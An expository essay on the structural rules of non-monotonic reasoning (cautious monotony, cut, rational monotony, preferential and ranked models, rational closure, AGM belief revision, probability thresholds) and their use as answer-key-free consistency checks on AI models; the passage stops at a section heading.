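# Which Structural Rationality Properties to Demand of an AI's Defeasible Inferences

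## What is a defeasible inference, and what is a structural property of one?

A defeasible inference is reasonable given the present information, but the reasoner may withdraw it on learning more. For example, someone sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained, then drops the conclusion after remembering that the street cleaners came this morning and noticing that the roofs are dry. Judging by the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001, last substantively revised in 2024), medical diagnosis and much of science rely on such inferences. A structural property is a condition on how a reasoner's inferences fit together, and one can check it without knowing which of the conclusions are true.

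In the stock example, which Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) use in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, a reasoner believes that most birds fly and that penguins are birds that do not. She learns that Tweety is a bird and infers that Tweety flies. Then she learns that Tweety is a penguin and withdraws the conclusion. Her original premises are still true, since most birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but with the added information they no longer support the conclusion.

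In classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, a theorem that follows from certain axioms still follows if you add another axiom. Logicians call this property monotony. If a conclusion follows from A, it also follows from A and B, for any B. The Tweety inference violates monotony, because "Tweety flies" follows defeasibly from "Tweety is a bird" but not from "Tweety is a bird and a penguin".

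If we give up monotony and put nothing in its place, any new fact may cancel any conclusion. A reasoner could then stop believing that Tweety flies on hearing that today is Tuesday without breaking any rule, though most people would think she had made a mistake. The structural rules are attempts to specify how much of monotony a sensible reasoner should keep.

### The notation

A |~ B means that a reasoner told only A concludes B. For example, "bird |~ flies" means that a reasoner told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. The set of all such pairs, which is usually infinite, is the reasoner's consequence relation. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) treats this relation as the information a reasoner has implicitly, in contrast to the short list of rules of thumb it could write down.

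Someone describing a reasoner writes "bird |~ flies" to record that the reasoner infers "flies" from "bird". It is not a sentence the reasoner asserts. A child's consequence relation can include this pair even if she has never framed a generalisation about birds. A language model may produce the sentence "birds normally fly" on request and still fail to draw the inference when a story mentions a bird. Kraus and colleagues introduced the symbol as a description from outside, though some later logicians use it as a connective inside the language, as in *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (2026).

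A |~ B is also stronger than the claim that, normally, either A is false or B is true. For example, a bird normally either is not a penguin or flies, because most birds fly, but it does not follow that penguins normally fly. "Penguin |~ flies" is about what to expect in the unusual case where the bird is a penguin, and a fact about usual cases may have no bearing on that.

### The rules

Eight rules make up the systems that logicians most often discuss.

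- *Reflexivity*: A |~ A. Told that Tweety is a bird, the reasoner concludes that Tweety is a bird.
- *Left logical equivalence*: if A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. If she concludes that Tweety flies from "Tweety is brown and a bird", she also concludes it from "Tweety is a bird and brown".
- *Right weakening*: if A |~ B and B logically implies C, then A |~ C. If she concludes that a bird flies, she also concludes that it flies or swims.
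- *And*: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A |~ B and C. If she concludes that a bird flies and, separately, that it has feathers, she concludes that it flies and has feathers.
- *Or*: if A |~ C and B |~ C, then A or B |~ C. If she expects a robin to fly and a sparrow to fly, she expects flight from a bird that is one or the other.
- *Cut*: if A |~ B, and A and B |~ C, then A |~ C. If she expects a bird to fly, and expects a flying bird to nest in trees, she already expects a bird to nest in trees.
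- *Cautious monotony*: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A and B |~ C. If she expects a bird to fly and to nest in trees, then learning that it does fly leaves her expecting the nest.
- *Rational monotony*: if A |~ C and it is not the case that A |~ not-B, then A and B |~ C. If she expects a bird to fly, and has no expectation that it is not brown, she expects a brown bird to fly.

Rational monotony is the only one of the eight properties whose conditions include an inference the reasoner does *not* make, which is harder to establish than one it does make. The other seven require an inference either unconditionally or given other inferences the reasoner makes.

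Logicians group the rules into systems of increasing strength. System C (for cumulative) is the weakest of the three below, System P (for preferential) adds "or" to C, and the rational system R adds rational monotony to P. "Derived" marks a rule that follows from the system's other rules, and "no" means that a reasoner can obey the system and still break the rule.

| Rule | System C | System P | Rational system R |
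|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | yes | yes | yes |
| Left logical equivalence | yes | yes | yes |
| Right weakening | yes | yes | yes |
| Cautious monotony | yes | yes | yes |
| Cut | yes | derived | derived |
| And | derived | yes | yes |
| Or | no | yes | yes |
| Rational monotony | no | no | yes |
| Monotony | no | no | no |

Presentations differ over which rules to take as basic. The table's last two columns follow Lehmann and Magidor, and Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues in *Analytic Tableaux Calculi for KLM Logics of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, who treat the "and" rule as basic and cut as derived. In System C, cut is basic and the "and" rule is derived. For example, suppose a reasoner expects a bird to fly and also expects it to have feathers. By cautious monotony, she expects a flying bird to have feathers. Logically, a flying bird with feathers both flies and has feathers. Cut lets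 her drop "with feathers" from the premises, because she expects a flying bird to have them, and then drop "flying", because she expects a bird to fly. She can now draw the single conclusion that a bird both flies and has feathers.

The table omits chaining, the familiar pattern that if A |~ B and B |~ C, then A |~ C. Penguins are birds and birds fly, so chaining would have the reasoner conclude that penguins fly. Kraus and colleagues prove that, given the rules of System C, chaining is equivalent to full monotony. The table also omits contraposition (if A |~ B, then not-B |~ not-A), which also restores monotony. Cut is a safe, weaker form of chaining because it requires C to follow from A and B together, not from B alone.

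Together, the rules also imply more than their modest wording suggests. Kraus and colleagues give the example of a reasoner with three inferences: penguin |~ bird, penguin |~ does not fly, and bird |~ flies. By cautious monotony, she infers that a penguin that is a bird does not fly. She can therefore accept the weaker statement "it is not a penguin or it does not fly" of birds that are penguins. The statement is trivially true of birds that are not penguins, so by "or" she accepts it of birds in general. Combining it with her expectation that birds fly and weakening the result, she must conclude that a bird is not a penguin.

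System P commits her to that inference even though nobody gave it to her. The inference also explains why Tweety is not a counterexample to rational monotony. That rule preserves conclusions only when new information does not contradict what she already expected, and learning that Tweety is a penguin contradicts one of her expectations.

The "Or" rule needs some care. A reasoner told that a certain parrot is male may conclude that a vet has tested it, because in many species nobody can tell the sex by looking. She may conclude the same if told that it is female, but if told only that it is male or female, she concludes nothing about vets. Kraus and colleagues saw that their rule fails if one reads A |~ B as "if all I know is A, I may suppose B", which is close to the definition above. They answer that such cases hide a claim about knowledge in the premise. The reasoner infers the vet's test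 from the fact that somebody knows the parrot is male, and once the premise states this, the rule no longer yields the bad conclusion. In practice, this means keeping conclusions about the bird itself, not about how anyone learned its sex.

### Accuracy and structure

To check whether the conclusion that Tweety flies is accurate, we have to look at Tweety. But we can check a structural property from the reasoner's answers alone, for example whether a reasoner who expects birds to fly also expects brown birds to fly. A reasoner can do well on accuracy and badly on structure, or the reverse.

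Imagine a man who grew up at an Antarctic station and thinks that penguins are the normal birds and that birds that fly are unusual. Told that Tweety is a bird, he concludes that Tweety is a penguin and doesn't fly. If told that Tweety is a brown bird, he still concludes that it doesn't fly, but if told that Tweety is a robin, he accepts that it does. He is wrong about most of the world's birds, but he breaks none of the eight rules. Lehmann and Magidor proved a result that explains why this is possible. If a reasoner ranks the possible cases from more to less normal, and concludes whatever holds in the most normal cases that fit the premise, then his inferences obey the whole rational system, whether or not the ranking matches the world (with infinitely many cases, a technical condition also has to hold).

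Chess gives a better example than birds of a reasoner that is mostly right but incoherent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). With no pawns on the board and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect either player's chances, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In the worst cases, a player's estimated winning chances shifted by up to 69%.

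Such boards are rare in real games. When the researchers swapped the two players' sides in 400,000 positions from a game database, only 0.4% of the ratings moved by more than 0.05. The engine is superb at chess and coherent most of the time, but it occasionally gives two very different ratings to what is in effect the same position. This is similar to violating left logical equivalence, except that the outputs are numbers rather than conclusions.

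Good average scores can hide inconsistencies between a model's answers, because each answer is scored separately. Li, He and Li (2026) make this point in *Beyond Calibration* about models that answer questions with probabilities. Evaluators check such a model for accuracy and for calibration, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A model can do fairly well on both and still give a probability of 0.7 that the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 that it does not.

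### Where the approach came from

By the early 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence had built several formal systems for defeasible reasoning. In default logic, for example, rules apply unless something blocks them, while circumscription assumes as few abnormalities as possible. The systems were alike mainly in lacking monotony. In 1985 the logician Dov Gabbay proposed classifying them by the properties they have. He proposed three minimum conditions for a relation to count as a logic: reflexivity, cut and what David Makinson later renamed cautious monotony.

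In 1990, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor carried out this programme by defining five systems, including System C, their version of Gabbay's proposal. They matched each system exactly to a family of models built from orderings of more and less normal situations, an idea they took from Yoav Shoham. Ernest Adams had already arrived at one of the five, System P, in the 1970s by working from the probability of conditionals. Its rules are now widely accepted as what Giordano and colleagues call a "conservative core" of default reasoning. Rational monotony is not widely accepted. Kraus and colleagues thought a reasoner who breaks it irrational, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it more controversial than cautious monotony and cites a counterexample by Robert Stalnaker.

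### Tests that need no answer key

These rules were meant for designers of logical systems, but they also appeal to people evaluating language models, because most evaluations compare the model's answers with an answer key, and good keys have become hard to find. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished problems, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The best AI agent got 98% of them right, but two of the problems left a convention unspecified, so the graders had to allow for more than one answer.

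Older answer keys can be much worse. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that a leading model appeared to have failed at every attempt. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 such failures to a faulty question, reference answer or grader, and the other four to the model's own mistakes.

To test cautious monotony, an evaluator needs three answers from the model: whether it concludes B from A, whether it concludes C from A, and whether it still concludes C from A and B together. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether C is true. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 160 items, checking the model's answers against the laws of probability. They asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, with its step-by-step thinking switched off, whether a label applied and whether it did not. They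 compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. By this measure, it rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs.

In a case like that, at least one of the answers must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which, as Fluri and colleagues say of their own checks. Inconsistency shows an error there because nobody disputes that a label either applies or does not. But a model that violates rational monotony has made a mistake only if good reasoners must obey it.

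## What do cautious monotony, cut and rational monotony guarantee?

A reasoner who obeys cautious monotony and cut can learn something she already expected without losing or gaining any conclusions. If she also obeys rational monotony, she keeps her old conclusions whenever new information doesn't contradict what she expected, though she may add new ones. Logicians prove these guarantees by modelling a reasoner who sorts possible situations by how normal they are.

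### States in order of normality

A preferential model consists of a set of states, a description of each state, and an order. Each state is one way things could be, and its description specifies whether each basic sentence, such as "Tweety is a penguin" or "Tweety flies", is true. The order records which states the reasoner considers more normal than others. No state is more normal than itself, and if x is more normal than y and y than z, then x is more normal than z. The order may leave two states uncompared.

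A |~ B holds exactly when B is true in all the most normal A-states. An A-state is a state in which A is true, and it is one of the most normal if no other A-state is more normal.

In a model with three states, Tweety is a healthy robin, a robin with a broken wing, or a penguin. The healthy robin is more normal than the other two, which are incomparable with each other. If the reasoner learns only that Tweety is a bird, she discards the two less normal states and concludes that Tweety flies. If she also learns that Tweety doesn't fly, the injured robin and the penguin both remain possible, and she draws no conclusion about which it is. Monotony fails because the extra premise removes the state that had made her discard the other two.

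Two states may share the same description, so a situation can count as abnormal when two alternatives are both available but not when only one of them is. Suppose one copy of a description is less normal than state E and the other copy is less normal than state F. If only E is available, the reasoner keeps the second copy, and if only F is available, it keeps the first. If both are available, it discards both copies. Yoav Shoham's earlier models didn't allow states to share a description, and Kraus and colleagues needed this to match System P exactly.

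### What the representation theorems establish

Kraus and colleagues proved that a consequence relation obeys all the rules of System P if and only if some preferential model produces it. Lehmann and Magidor proved the same for the rational system and ranked models. A ranked model is a preferential model that places every state on a single scale, with ties allowed, so that one state is more normal than another exactly when it is lower on the scale.

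The previous section used the easier half of the second theorem, that someone who ranks his cases, as the man from the Antarctic station does, obeys the rules. The harder half is the converse. Given any relation that obeys System P, Kraus and colleagues build a model for it. They call a situation normal for A if everything the reasoner concludes from A is true in it. Each state of the model pairs a situation with a sentence it is normal for. The pair (m, A) counts as more normal than (n, B) if the reasoner concludes A from "A or B" and B is false in m. Descriptions can repeat because the same situation can appear in several pairs.

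A reasoner's inferences obey all the rules of System P if and only if at least one order of normality could have produced them. She need not have such an order in mind, and Kraus and colleagues say they use the models only as a technical tool for studying the rules.

The models let us check an inference by picturing states instead of constructing a proof. Suppose that if Ann comes to a party we expect Ben, if Ben comes we expect Cara, and if Cara comes we expect Ann. System P guarantees that we should then expect Cara if Ann comes, although the weaker System C does not. Chaining isn't valid in general, but here the chain closes into a loop. To see why that matters, we start from one of the most normal states in which Ann comes. Ben comes in it too. If it isn't also one of the most normal Ben-states, we move to a more normal state that is. Cara comes in that state, so we can move in the same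 way to one of the most normal Cara-states, where Ann comes. But no Ann-state is more normal than the one we started from, so we never moved, and Cara comes in that state.

System C has its own representation theorem, which matches its rules to models where each state carries a set of possible situations instead of one. The original proof relied on classical negation and implication. Kontinen, Meier and Sauerwald (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Cumulative Propositional Dependence Logics*, proved the same result for a logic that has neither and is built for statements such as "the value of p fixes the value of q". So the link between the rules of System C and orders of normality doesn't depend on those parts of classical logic.

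### Learning what one already expected

Cut and cautious monotony together are equivalent to one principle, which Kraus and colleagues state as their first lemma: if A |~ B, then A has exactly the same defeasible conclusions as "A and B".

The proof takes two lines. Assume that A |~ B.

- If A |~ C, then by cautious monotony A and B |~ C, so adding B loses nothing.
- If A and B |~ C, then by cut A |~ C, so adding B gains nothing.

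Conversely, anyone who accepts the principle has accepted both rules, since each rule is one direction of it.

This holds in a preferential model because, if A |~ B, then B is true in all the most normal A-states. Adding B as a premise removes only less normal states, so the most normal states stay the same and so do the conclusions.

This argument requires every discarded A-state to have a most normal A-state below it. Kraus and colleagues call this condition smoothness, and any model with finitely many states satisfies it. Without it, cautious monotony can fail. For example, the A-states might form an endless series, each more normal than the one before. None of them is most normal, so every sentence is trivially true in all the most normal A-states, and the reasoner concludes everything from A, including B and not-B. If B is true only in the least normal state of the series, that is the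 only state she considers when she reasons from "A and B". She then concludes only what is true in that state, so she loses conclusions she had drawn from A, including not-B.

Together, cautious monotony and cut let a reasoner use intermediate conclusions as premises. Suppose a doctor expects flu, given a patient's symptoms. If she obeys both rules, she can add flu to her premises and still draw exactly the conclusions she could have drawn from the symptoms alone. Each intermediate conclusion she adds leaves the full set of conclusions unchanged, so a colleague with the same symptoms and the same consequence relation can add different ones, or add them in a different order, and reach the same result.

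A doctor who breaks cautious monotony may drop a conclusion just because she wrote down a step she already accepted. If she breaks cut, writing the step down may lead her to a conclusion she didn't draw from the symptoms alone. The same goes for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the model obeys both rules, its answer doesn't depend on which expected steps it spells out.

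Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that cut makes a plausible conclusion as secure as the assumptions behind it, with no loss of confidence along the chain of inferences. Someone who thinks that every defeasible step lowers confidence a little will want to reject the rule. Gabbay, who had made cut one of his three minimum conditions, later suggested replacing it with a weaker condition.

Kraus and colleagues offer three arguments for cautious monotony, the first taken from Gabbay. If A is reason enough to believe both B and C, then A and B together should be reason enough to believe C, because A was enough anyway and the reasoner already expected B given A. But "A was enough anyway" would support full monotony just as well, since knowing that Tweety is a bird was also enough to conclude that Tweety flies until we learned that Tweety is a penguin. So the argument has to rest on the reasoner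 having expected B, which is close to restating the rule.

The second argument is practical. We learn new facts all the time and would like to change our minds as little as possible. Under cautious monotony and cut, learning a fact we already expected requires no changes. I think the designer of a reasoning system would value this, but it shows only that the rule is convenient, not that anyone who breaks it has made a mistake.

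The third argument is an example. Suppose we say that we expect rain tonight and that Fireball should normally win tomorrow's race. Most people would conclude that we expect Fireball to win even if it rains tonight, because they assume our forecast took the likely rain into account. The rule requires a reasoner to do the same, so that her conclusions from A already allow for everything else she expects from A.

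David Makinson showed that default logic, an established system, satisfies cut but sometimes violates cautious monotony, even when its rules are of the simplest kind.

### A failure of rational monotony in three states

A reasoner can satisfy all of System P and still violate rational monotony. Lehmann and Magidor credit Makinson with a three-state example. In a concrete version, A is "this is a restaurant on Mill Street", B is "it is new" and C is "it opens on Mondays". A is true in all three states.

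- x: the restaurant is old and opens on Mondays (C and not B).
- y: it is new and opens on Mondays (B and C).
- z: it is new and closed on Mondays (B and not C).

The reasoner finds x more normal than z and makes no other comparison. When she hears only that the place is a restaurant on Mill Street (A), she discards z because x is more normal, which leaves x and y. The restaurant opens on Mondays (C) in both, so A |~ C. It is new (B) in y, so she doesn't conclude that it is old, and A |~ not-B fails. Rational monotony therefore requires her to expect a new restaurant on Mill Street to open on Mondays. But when she hears that the restaurant is new, she rules out x, where it is old. She has never compared y with z, so both remain, and she no longer concludes C because the restaurant is closed on Mondays in z.

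The failure disappears if she ranks all three states on one scale. She still puts x below z, meaning that x is more normal, but now she must also place y, which has five possible positions.

| Position of y (new and open) | What she concludes from A | What she concludes from A and B |
|---|---|---|
| More normal than x | new, open | open |
| Level with x | open | open |
| Between x and z | old, open | open |
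| Level with z | old, open | nothing about Mondays |
| Less normal than z | old, open | closed |

In the top two rows she has no expectation that the restaurant is old, and she keeps "open" when she learns that it is new. In the bottom two rows she gives up "open". Rational monotony permits this because she expected the restaurant to be old, and the news contradicts that expectation.

The general proof is similar. Suppose that A |~ C holds in a ranked model and A |~ not-B does not. Then B is true in at least one of the most normal A-states. The most normal A-states all share the lowest position of any A-state, so this is also the lowest position for "A and B". Every most normal state for "A and B" is therefore a most normal A-state. C is true in all of those, so (A and B) |~ C.

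Uncompared states behave differently from tied ones. In the restaurant example, she leaves x and y uncompared, and also y and z, yet she ranks x as more normal than z. This couldn't happen with ties, because if x is tied with y and y is tied with z, then x is tied with z.

Kraus and colleagues think that a reasoner should not get into this position. They suggest that if we expect a party to be great but won't say that it will be great even if Peter comes, we should expect Peter to stay away. The woman on Mill Street can answer that she hasn't compared all the cases. Whether that is a good answer depends on whether a reasonable person may leave such comparisons open.

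System P permits even stranger gaps. Suppose that a great party with Peter is more normal than a dull one without him, that a great party without Peter is more normal than a dull one with him, and that we make no other comparisons. Then we expect the party to be great. If we learn that Peter is coming, we no longer expect this, because we haven't compared great and dull parties with him. If we learn that he isn't coming, we no longer expect it either, because we haven't compared great and dull parties without him. So we lose the expectation whichever we learn, even though one of the two must be true. Kraus and colleagues call the condition that forbids this "negation rationality". It follows from rational monotony but is weaker, so someone who finds rational monotony too demanding could still insist on it.

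### From a short list of rules to a full relation

System P derives much less from a few rules, such as "birds fly" and "penguins don't", than the people who write them down expect. From "bird |~ flies" alone, it doesn't derive that green birds fly, even though nothing in the rules suggests that colour matters. Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak (2026), in *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic*, note that logicians often consider System P too weak for this reason.

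Lehmann and Magidor proved that accepting whatever holds in every ranked model of the rules yields exactly the inferences that System P already yields. For example, green birds fly in some ranked models of "birds fly", but in others they are abnormal and don't. Rational monotony requires a reasoner who expects birds to fly either to expect green birds to fly too or to expect birds not to be green, but it doesn't determine which. To get from a list of rules to a full inference relation, she has to choose one ranking.

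Lehmann and Magidor's choice, which they call rational closure, makes every state as normal as the rules allow. Judea Pearl published his own version as System Z. The three penguin rules from the previous section (penguins are birds, penguins don't fly, birds fly) show how rational closure works.

The process first treats the rules as implications without exceptions. A flying bird that isn't a penguin satisfies all three. No penguin can, because it would have to be a bird and therefore fly, and it would also have to not fly. Penguins are therefore exceptional. The process then sets aside the rule about birds in general and keeps the two about penguins. A penguin can satisfy both, as a bird that doesn't fly. No exceptional rules remain, so the process stops, and the states fall into three ranks.

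| Rank | Which rules the state breaks | States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Birds that fly and aren't penguins; things that are neither birds nor penguins |
| 1 | Only "birds fly" | Birds that don't fly, whether penguins or not |
| 2 | At least one penguin rule | Penguins that fly or aren't birds |

The reasoner infers B from A if B is true in all the A-states at the lowest rank where A is true. The lowest-ranked birds fly, and the lowest-ranked penguins don't. None of the rules mentions colour, so there are green and brown birds at rank 0 and penguins of every colour at rank 1, and she concludes that green birds fly and that black penguins don't. If she hears of a bird that doesn't fly, she draws no conclusion about whether it is a penguin, since rank 1 includes flightless birds that are penguins and others that aren't. With n rules, the procedure needs at most about n² consistency checks.

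Lehmann and Magidor justify this ranking with an imaginary debate between two people who accept the same rules but extend them differently. One objects that the other's extension contains an inference that hers lacks. He can reply by pointing to an inference that her extension contains and his lacks, if it concerns a situation that is more normal by her own standards. Someone defending the rational closure can answer every such objection from a defender of any other extension, and can always raise one that the other person can't answer. Every finite list of rules has exactly one extension like this. Rational closure also satisfies a form of the guarantee in the first lemma, since adding a rule it already contains to the list leaves the closure unchanged.

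Its main weakness is that exceptional cases inherit nothing from the general rules. Add "birds normally have feathers" to the list, and it still doesn't follow that penguins have feathers. Once the procedure reaches rank 1, it has set aside all the rules about birds in general, including the one about feathers, which causes no conflict. Lehmann and Magidor discuss a similar case, in which most Swedes are tall and blond and Jon is a short Swede. We can't conclude by rational closure that Jon is blond, because short Swedes are exceptional.

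They defend this result. If short Swedes turn out to be mostly blond, we can add a rule that says so. But if the system had inferred that short Swedes are blond, and only half of them turned out to be, we couldn't remove the inference, because a list can contain "short Swedes are normally blond" or "short Swedes are normally not blond" but can't record that neither holds. This is a sensible argument about maintaining a database, but it gives us no reason to think that a person who expects Jon to be blond has reasoned badly.

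Lexicographic closure, another method that Leisegang and colleagues discuss, gives the opposite answer because it also counts how many rules a state breaks. A short, blond Swede breaks one rule and a short, dark Swede breaks two, so by this method Jon is probably blond. Both methods rank all the states on one scale and therefore satisfy rational monotony, so testing for that property alone could not show which method handles Jon correctly.

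Rational closure can also infer too much. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and rich people are normally Republicans. Rational closure then infers that Quakers are normally not rich, even though we have no information about their wealth. Lehmann and Magidor themselves call this conclusion debatable.

### The same conditions in belief revision

Philosophers reached much the same conditions by studying how a set of beliefs should change when a new sentence comes in. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson published a theory of such change, known as AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out AGM's six basic postulates and two supplementary ones.

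For a fixed set of initial beliefs, A |~ B holds when the reasoner believes B after revising those beliefs by A. Under this translation, most of the AGM postulates become rules from the previous section.

| AGM postulate | What it requires | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Success | After revising by A, she believes A | Reflexivity |
| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences lead to the same revised beliefs | Left logical equivalence |
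| Closure | She believes whatever follows logically from her revised beliefs | Right weakening and "and" |
| Superexpansion | Anything she believes after revising by "A and B" follows from B together with her beliefs after revising by A | "Or", given the other rules |
| Subexpansion | If revising by A doesn't make her believe not-B, she can add B to the result and still believe all of it after revising by "A and B" | Rational monotony |

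To check the last row, suppose that A |~ C and that A |~ not-B fails. After revising by A, she believes C and doesn't believe not-B. Subexpansion then requires her to believe C after revising by "A and B", so A and B |~ C. Conversely, if C follows from B and what she believes after revising by A, then A |~ "if B, then C". By rational monotony, she keeps this conditional after revising by "A and B", and since she then also believes B, she concludes C.

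Two of the remaining basic postulates, inclusion and vacuity, cover the case where A is empty. Vacuity applies when B is compatible with her initial beliefs, in which case she should simply add B and its logical consequences without removing anything. The requirement to keep all her old beliefs is rational monotony for a reasoner who starts with no premise.

The last postulate, consistency, has no counterpart among the eight rules. It forbids a reasoner from reaching a contradiction by revising her beliefs with a consistent sentence. Kraus and colleagues deliberately allow such contradictions so that a reasoner can rule out a possibility completely. Their example is "I am the Queen of England", from which most people would be willing to conclude anything.

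Cautious monotony doesn't appear in the table because it follows from other AGM postulates. If she believes B after revising by A, and A is consistent, then by the consistency postulate she doesn't also believe not-B. Subexpansion therefore applies, and she keeps all her conclusions when she revises by "A and B" instead. The six basic postulates alone don't guarantee this, because they place no condition on how the two revisions relate when both A and "A and B" contradict her initial beliefs.

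Adam Grove's model of belief revision also matches the ranked models. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of possible worlds surrounded by larger and larger spheres, each adding worlds further from what she believes. The innermost sphere corresponds to rank 0. To revise by A, she finds the smallest sphere that contains any A-worlds and believes whatever is true in all the A-worlds in it. Grove proved that these spheres produce exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

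The translation keeps the initial beliefs fixed, so rational monotony compares what a reasoner would believe on hearing A with what she would believe on hearing "A and B" from the same starting point. It doesn't constrain what she should believe if she hears A, revises her beliefs, and then hears B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to represent such repeated changes as one of the much-discussed problems in the field.

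## Must a reasoner who works with probabilities obey them?

A reasoner can assign consistent probabilities, conclude whatever is probable enough, and still violate cautious monotony, cut and rational monotony. The laws of probability limit how badly she can violate cautious monotony and cut, but not rational monotony.

Threshold acceptance is the policy of concluding B from A whenever P(B|A), the probability of B given A, is at least a fixed level, such as 0.9. P(B|A) is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A. If A has probability zero, everything counts as following from it.

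### How far a conclusion can fall

Suppose a friend has booked a table at one of a town's 100 restaurants, and a visitor thinks each is equally likely. Ninety of them take cards and ninety open on Mondays. If she expects whatever has a probability of at least 0.9, she expects the restaurant to take cards and expects it to open on Mondays. In the worst case, all ten restaurants that close on Mondays take cards, so only 80 of the 90 that take cards open on Mondays, or about 0.889. If she then learns that the restaurant takes cards, as she expected, she stops expecting it to open on Mondays, which violates cautious monotony. The probability can't fall any lower, because all ten Monday closures are already among the restaurants that take cards.

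She breaks the "and" rule in the same town. Only 80 of the 100 restaurants both take cards and open on Mondays, so she accepts each conclusion but not the two together. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005) show in *Towards a Mental Probability Logic* that if two conclusions have probabilities x and y, the probability of their conjunction is at least x + y − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of x and y.

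For cut, the lowest probability the conclusion can have is the product of the two premises' probabilities. Suppose that 90 of 100 restaurants take cards, 81 of those 90 open on Mondays, and the ten that take only cash all close on Mondays. The visitor expects a restaurant to take cards, and expects one that takes cards to open on Mondays. But only 81 of the 100 open on Mondays, so she doesn't expect that of a restaurant in general.

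Rational monotony can fail much more badly. Take a city with 1,000 restaurants, of which 900 open on Mondays and 101 are new. The visitor expects a restaurant to open on Mondays. She doesn't conclude that it is old, because 899 out of 1,000 is just under her threshold. Rational monotony therefore requires her to expect a new restaurant to open on Mondays. But the 100 restaurants that close on Mondays may all be new. In that case, only one of the 101 new restaurants opens on Mondays, so she should give a new restaurant a probability of about 1% of opening then.

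A higher threshold brings the other guarantees close to 1 but doesn't help rational monotony, because we can always make the new restaurants slightly more common than the Monday closures.

| Rule | Lowest probability of the conclusion, premises at 0.9 | Premises at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious monotony | 0.889 | 0.990 |
| Or | 0.818 | 0.980 |
| Cut | 0.81 | 0.980 |
| And | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Rational monotony | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
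| Monotony | 0 | 0 |

Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, left open whether the loss under rational monotony has any interesting bound. If "she doesn't conclude not-B" means only that not-B falls short of the threshold, the city example shows that there is no such bound. But the guarantee improves quickly when B is a serious possibility. If half of the 1,000 restaurants are new, at least 400 of the 500 new ones open on Mondays, a proportion of 0.8.

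### The lottery

Using the "and" rule once loses little probability, but the losses can add up. Makinson calls the rule "lossy", like a method for compressing images. The improbability of a conjunction is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its parts, so if ten conclusions each have a probability of 0.999, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.99, but if each has a probability of 0.9, the conjunction may have a probability of 0.

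In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.9 chance of losing. A reasoner who accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.9 concludes, for each ticket, that it will lose. If she also obeys the "and" rule, she concludes that all ten will lose, which has a probability of 0 because she knows that one will win.

Henry Kyburg, who first presented this paradox in 1959, used a million tickets. The paradox arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. Kyburg gave up the "and" rule, and he called attachment to it "conjunctivitis". Others say we shouldn't believe that any particular ticket will lose, however long its odds. Kyburg objected that such a strict standard would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

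The problem also arises without numbers. Makinson noticed that an author may stand by every statement in her book and still write in the preface that some errors must remain. She believes each statement but not their conjunction, and she seems sensible.

### Which rules hold at every threshold

Reflexivity, left logical equivalence and right weakening hold for threshold acceptance as they stand. Three other rules hold in weaker forms:

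- *Weakened cautious monotony*: if A |~ (B and C), then A and B |~ C.
- *Exclusive or*: if A |~ C and B |~ C, and A and B can't both be true, then A or B |~ C.
- *Weak and*: if A |~ B, and C is certain given A, then A |~ B and C.

These six rules make up System O. The weakened form of cautious monotony has a short proof. P(C|A and B) equals P(B and C|A) divided by P(B|A). Since P(B|A) is at most 1, P(C|A and B) is at least P(B and C|A), which reaches the threshold by assumption. If "A and B" has probability zero, the conclusion holds by convention.

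The visitor could lose her conclusion that the restaurant opens on Mondays because she had never accepted that it both takes cards and opens on Mondays. If she had accepted that conjunction, learning that the restaurant takes cards could not have removed the conclusion at any threshold. An evaluator who wants to rule out the threshold as the explanation for a lost conclusion should therefore ask about B and C together.

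Makinson and James Hawthorne conjectured in 2007 that System O captures every rule of threshold acceptance that has finitely many positive premises. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds refuted this two years later. In one of their counterexamples, a patient has exactly one of three illnesses. A doctor expects recovery if it is the first or second illness, if it is the second or third, and if it is the first or third. She must then also expect recovery when she knows only that it is one of the three. Each illness appears in two of the three pairs, so the overall recovery rate is an average of the pairs' rates and can't be below all of them. Threshold acceptance therefore obeys this rule, but the rule doesn't follow from System O.

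A threshold reasoner also obeys negation rationality, which System P doesn't guarantee. If she expects a great party, she can't drop that expectation both if she learns that Peter is coming and if she learns that he isn't. The probability of a great party is a weighted average of its probability with Peter and its probability without him, so at least one of the two is no lower than the average.

### Why System P returns near certainty

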